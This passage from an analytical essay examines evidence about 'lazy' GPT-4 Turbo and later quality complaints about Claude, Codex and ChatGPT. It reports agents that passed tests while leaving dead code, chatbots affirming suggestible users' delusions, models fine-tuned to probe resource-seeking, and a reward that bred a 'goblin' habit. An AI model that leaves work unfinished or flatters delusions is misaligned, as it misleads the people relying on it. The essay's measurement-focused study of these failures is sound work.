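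Ordinary users preferred GPT-4 Turbo too. In April 2024, Diet (2024) pointed out on OpenAI's forum, in *How to deal with "lazy" GPT 4*, that the Turbo models ranked above the older ones in LMSYS's ratings. LMSYS had collected more than 130,000 votes for these ratings by December 2023. But visitors to its site judge answers to whatever they happen to ask, and a model can win most of those comparisons while still leaving gaps in a 500-line file.

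### Unfinished work in newer models

Coding tools have since become agents, which edit files and run tests themselves, and newer benchmarks test for subtler kinds of unfinished work. In 2026, Scale Labs released a refactoring test that also grades whether the agent cleaned up after itself. Its tasks require about twice as many lines of changes as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a well-known coding benchmark. According to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 48.57. TestingCatalog's *scale labs debuts new refactoring leaderboard* reports that agents often passed the tests but left behind dead code, unused imports and calls to old versions of functions. Gauthier's four conditions would have missed many of these faults.

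SlopCodeBench tests agents on extending their own programs across 93 checkpoints in 20 problems. It calls the leading agents "exceptionally lazy" because they don't refactor when they should. That complaint is about how the agents organise their code, whereas users of GPT-4 Turbo complained about missing code.

People also still suspect that a new model is worse than the old one. In August 2026, some users felt that Claude Opus 4.8 was better than its successor, Opus 5, so the makers of the web framework Ruby on Rails added the older model to their benchmark. Opus 4.8 completed 79% of its runs and Opus 5 completed 92% (Ruby on Rails, 2026). With 63 runs each, that gap is about two standard errors. They ran every model at its provider's default effort level, which sets how much work the model puts into a task, so the result may not hold at other settings.

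## How far outside evidence can identify a cause

Even a large gap on Gauthier's benchmark would not have shown why GPT-4 Turbo left work unfinished. To say that a particular kind of training made the model lazy is to make several claims at once, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the next. From weakest to strongest, the claims are:

1. The answers changed by more than chance would produce.
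2. OpenAI was serving something different, so the change did not come from users' questions or users' own software.
3. The weights were different, and the system prompt, tools and serving cannot explain the change.
4. Post-training caused the change, and new pre-training did not.
5. Within post-training, the cause was reinforcement learning for capability, which rewards a model for solving problems.

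Each claim depends on those above it. Someone who was 80% sure of each one, given the ones before, would be only 33% sure of the last (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In 2023, people often skipped most of the list when arguing about the cause. Krishnan, for example, attributed truncated tables and unread files directly to safety training, which is as specific a cause as reinforcement learning for capability.

### How far the 2023 evidence goes

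| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users' screenshots and stories | None on their own | Luck, and changes in what people asked for |
| Lynch's test of May and December dates | The answers changed | Whether OpenAI changed anything, since Lynch altered the prompt himself |
| Tu and colleagues' jump of 24 March 2023 | The answers changed | Whether the cause lay with OpenAI or with the data collection |
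| Chen and colleagues' March and June snapshots | The weights were different, if OpenAI described the update correctly | Which part of the update mattered |
| Gauthier's scores for the June GPT-4 and November GPT-4 Turbo | None, because the gap was within chance | Whether GPT-4 Turbo was lazier at all |
| GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of later events | The weights were different | Whether that difference caused the laziness |
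| OpenAI's release of a new snapshot to reduce laziness | OpenAI thought new weights would help | What it changed in them |

Chen and colleagues narrowed down the cause further than most because they sent the same prompts to two named snapshots. Neither the questions nor ChatGPT's system prompt can explain the differences they found. The remaining possible causes are the weights and the way the models were served. OpenAI's statement that it had fine-tuned the June model is the best reason to attribute the differences to the weights, and the main evidence that the June changes came from post-training.

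Outsiders could at least confirm, without relying on OpenAI, that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had different weights, because GPT-4 Turbo had a later knowledge cut-off. They could ask both API models about the events of 2022 with no search tool attached. No serving setting can add information about those events, and a hidden prompt could supply only a handful of facts, so any difference in their answers beyond that had to come from the weights.

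But the later cut-off also makes it much harder to attribute the laziness to post-training, since Narayanan and Kapoor's rule of thumb assumes unchanged pre-training. OpenAI must have trained GPT-4 Turbo on newer text, either by continuing with an existing model or by starting a new one. The laziness could have come from that text, from the post-training that followed, or from the combination. The newer text probably included some of ChatGPT's answers, which people had been posting online since November 2022, though nobody has shown that this mattered. Comparing the June and November models can't separate these possibilities. No public evidence from 2023 bears on whether reinforcement learning for capability played a role.

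### Telling a real change from noise

Outsiders can now establish the weaker claims more firmly than they did in 2023. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University checks whether a set of test questions gives consistent results and detects known changes. He made fine-tuned copies of two small open models and asked them, for instance, whether they would take more access or resources than a task needed.

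For the null test, every copy answered every question twice. Two sets of answers from the same copy typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference looked statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. Running an unmodified model on different servers also changed its score by up to about 3 points. A difference of a few points between two snapshots may therefore come only from sampling and hardware.

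Kaplan also needed to know that his questions could detect a real change. He trained copies on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers, which he calls the dose. He tested one of the models, Qwen, with its written reasoning switched off. Its rate of acceptable answers on the self-interest questions fell by 5 percentage points at a dose of 25%, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. The copies had the same starting point and the same amount of training, so he could attribute the fall to the harmful answers. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with GPT-4 Turbo, because OpenAI changed many things at once and disclosed few of them.

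With written reasoning switched on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers lost only about 1 point. Its weights had changed a great deal, but that test could not have detected the change. A finding of "no difference" therefore applies only to the set-up where it was measured. The same caution applies to Gauthier's benchmark, where the format of the answer mattered far more than the version of the model.

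Kaplan therefore reports how large a change each comparison could have missed. The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For Gauthier's comparison of the June GPT-4 (26%) and GPT-4 Turbo (20%), the standard error was about 6.3 points, so the benchmark could reliably detect only a gap of about 18 points. The 90% interval runs from GPT-4 Turbo being 4 points better to its being 16 points worse:

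6 ± 1.645 × 6.3 ≈ −4 to 16

A model that finished 16 fewer jobs per hundred would annoy many programmers, but 89 tasks were too few to rule out a drop that large. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might narrow the interval somewhat. Halving the smallest detectable gap takes four times as many tasks. Better scoring would help much less, at least in Kaplan's data, where the automatic scorer accounted for only 2–16% of the noise and the models' randomness for most of the rest. He did not test closed models or updates by a provider, so his noise figures don't carry over directly to GPT-4.

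#### A test for a changed API model

A developer who suspects that an API model has changed can use a permutation test, which doesn't require knowing what to look for. Suppose the developer sends 50 varied prompts ten times each, stores the 500 answers, and does the same a month later. A program then scores how different any two answers to the same prompt are, for example by the share of words they don't have in common, and calculates:

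D = 2A − B − C

A is the average difference between an answer from the first batch and one from the second. B and C are the average differences between answers within each batch. If the model has not changed, answers from different months differ about as much as answers from the same month, so D is close to zero.

To find out how large D could be by luck, the program shuffles the dates among the answers to each prompt, recalculates D, and repeats this a thousand times. If only ten of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, luck would produce such a value about 1% of the time. The test picks up changes in length, format or tone that an accuracy score would miss. Both batches should cover the same hours and weekdays, because Tschisgale and Wulff found a daily cycle in GPT-4o. Even then, a positive result doesn't show whether the cause was new weights, a new chip or an edited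 hidden prompt.

#### A reversal under one API name

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a large change of this kind in ChatGPT-5. They had another model play a suggestible user in 14 conversations of 20 turns, and scored the chatbot's replies for harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. Their early October 2025 tests used the API name gpt-5-chat-latest. SpiralBench, a benchmark project, had run the same 14 opening prompts under that name in mid-August. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful by about ten to one, and by October the balance had reversed.

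The reversal is probably real. GPT-4o's scores stayed roughly the same between the two dates, which would be surprising if differences in how the two teams ran their tests had caused the change. But Kirgis and colleagues report no same-day repeat, and the size of the change is uncertain because it depends on an AI grader. When research assistants graded the October conversations, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by only about 2.6 to one.

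The model name is an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far in writing that the "version" had stayed the same. Their result is good evidence that OpenAI was serving something different in October, but it doesn't show whether the company had moved the alias to new weights or changed something around the existing ones.

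They also tested the ChatGPT website, with assistants copying messages by hand, and found that an API test can be a poor guide to the app. GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.4 on the website, where it also suggested outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI had offered the API version specifically so that people could evaluate the app's model. Most measurements of GPT-4 in 2023 also used the API, without even that assurance that the model matched the app's.

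### Later complaints with a disclosed cause

Between September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI investigated several complaints much like those of 2023 and published their findings. These cases give some idea of how often a careful outsider would have guessed the cause correctly.

#### Claude's faulty servers

In August and early September 2025, users said that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse or inconsistent answers. At first this looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had found and fixed two bugs. One had worsened the answers to a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, and to more of them from 29 August. Anthropic also said that it never intentionally degrades its models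 because of demand, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

Anthropic's full account, a week later, covered three faults. InfoQ lists them as misrouted requests, a wrong configuration on Google's TPU chips, and a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. In the worst hour they affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic wrote, in a passage Willison quoted, that infrastructure bugs alone had caused the problems. Users had correctly noticed that the answers were worse, but it would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic had swapped the model.

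Outsiders could have measured the fault because it affected the API, but perhaps only by asking a great many questions. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right, but only 40% when a request hits the fault. If 16% of requests hit it, accuracy falls by 6.4 points, and an 80% chance of detecting the drop takes about 680 questions before the fault begins and 680 after. If only 1% of requests hit it, accuracy falls by 0.4 points, and the same test takes about 158,000 questions each time. A user whose requests kept going to a faulty server would have noticed much sooner.

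#### Codex and its small faults

Around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began to say it had become worse. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of this in its own use or in its main product figures, but assigned a team of engineers to investigate full-time. The team reported that it had found no large fault that would explain a consistent decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

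The team did find several small faults. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also did worse the more often it had to compress a long conversation into a summary, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. Users were attaching more outside tools, although their sessions had not become much longer. So how people used Codex may have contributed, as Welinder had argued about GPT-4 in 2023, along with defects in the service.

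To find the hardware problem, the team tested each type of machine and trained models to predict which users would stay, using the server, time of day and software version, among other things. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know which machine answered them. They could inspect Codex's client, the program on the user's own computer, because OpenAI publishes its code. On 8 January 2026 an outside developer reported a fault there, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch writes that the fault came from a security step that ran before the program started, and that OpenAI's inquiry had not identified it. But the affected version came out on 1 October, so the fault can't explain complaints from mid-September.

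A well-equipped team with full access spent a week on the problem and still missed something in its own public code, so it is plausible that OpenAI never found a single cause for ChatGPT's laziness in 2023.

#### Claude Code and a brevity instruction

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic found the early reports hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes, none of them in the weights:

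- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. The model became forgetful and repeated itself until the fix on 10 April.
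- On 16 April, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

Because the changes affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. The caching bug alone took more than a week to find, partly because two unrelated internal experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. Fortune (2026) reported that critics said the company had not been open about the problems, and that it replied it had documented the causes "in full".

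Anthropic lowered the effort setting on purpose, after its tests found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort. It explained the new default to users inside the product. In the same account, it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Both can be true if a small loss of quality in exchange for speed doesn't count as degrading. OpenAI's denial in December 2023 that the laziness was intentional could be read the same way.

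The word limits are the closest parallel to the suspicion that OpenAI had told ChatGPT to be brief. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. Only a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. So an instruction to be brief can harm coding, and a company can miss the harm in testing. This makes a similar instruction in the ChatGPT app more plausible as one contributor to the 2023 complaints, though not to those from API users.

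The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so a researcher who tested only the API in April 2026 would have found nothing wrong and might have wrongly dismissed the complaints of Claude Code's users. To locate the fault, outsiders would have had to send the same tasks to Claude Code and to the API at the same effort level on the same day. In November 2023, the same comparison between the ChatGPT app and gpt-4-1106-preview could have shown whether the app's prompt and tools made the laziness worse, but nobody seems to have published one.

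#### Goblins and a reward for playfulness

The best-documented case of reinforcement learning producing an unwanted habit is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI noticed the increase in an internal check at the time but did not find it especially alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI published an explanation in April 2026.

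The clue was ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of other responses. OpenAI then compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the answers with creatures scored higher on the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Goblins also became more common, by nearly the same proportion, in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had apparently spread beyond the setting that OpenAI had rewarded. Later training on the model's own answers could reinforce it.

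Outsiders could see that OpenAI's models often mentioned goblins, and some inferred more. Codex's system prompt turned out to contain an instruction about goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Mollick as writing that such prompts are usually minimal, so he assumed the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. He was right, but he could not have traced the habit to the reward behind it without training records.

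OpenAI's evidence is strong, but OpenAI does not describe training two otherwise identical models with and without the reward. The reward was also for style, so if the laziness of 2023 had a similar origin, the nearest equivalent would be a reward for brevity. There would still be no support for the idea that reinforcement learning for capability caused it.

Mentions of goblins are also much easier to investigate than laziness. A program can count a word, but judging whether an answer is complete requires understanding the request. Even so, the goblin inquiry took about five months from the first check to the published cause. In 2024, OpenAI released its intended fix for laziness less than twelve weeks after it launched GPT-4 Turbo, possibly without any such inquiry. When goblins appeared in GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's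 prompt telling the model not to mention them.

### Records and tests that would settle the laziness case

OpenAI could trace the goblins through training, but outsiders in 2023 had only finished models, released months apart with many changes between them. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. If OpenAI kept the checkpoints of GPT-4 Turbo, it could give each one the same long coding jobs and see when placeholders became common. That would show whether they arose in pre-training or post-training, which comparing finished snapshots can't do.

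Finding the training stage where the change arose would not identify the cause, because a single stage can combine many rewards. OpenAI would then need to train copies from the same checkpoint with and without the suspected reward, as Kaplan did with different amounts of harmful advice. It would also need several runs of each kind if training varies as much as its staff have said.

| Record or test | What it would decide |
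|---|---|
| OpenAI's log of changes to ChatGPT in November and December 2023, including the update of 11 November | Whether the app's model, prompt, tools or serving changed while complaints were growing |
| Counts of unfinished answers in ChatGPT before and after 6 November, for requests of similar length | Whether failures became more common, or only complaints |
| The June GPT-4 and November GPT-4 Turbo, run many times on the same long jobs with several wordings | Whether GPT-4 Turbo was lazier, and by how much |
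| The November weights under different system prompts, dates and serving settings | Whether anything besides the weights contributed |
| Checkpoints from pre-training and each stage of post-training | When the habit appeared |
| Reward scores for complete and abbreviated versions of the same programs | Whether training favoured abbreviated work |
| Copies trained from one checkpoint with and without the suspected reward | Whether that reward caused the habit |

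OpenAI may well have kept the weights of the retired models and could still run most of these tests. The only source left to outsiders is the logs of companies that used the API in 2023. A firm that moved the same routine coding jobs from gpt-4-0613 to gpt-4-1106-preview could count the placeholders before and after the switch. With enough jobs, the counts would show whether the new model left more work unfinished, at least for that firm's prompts. They would not show why, because the logs contain only prompts and responses.
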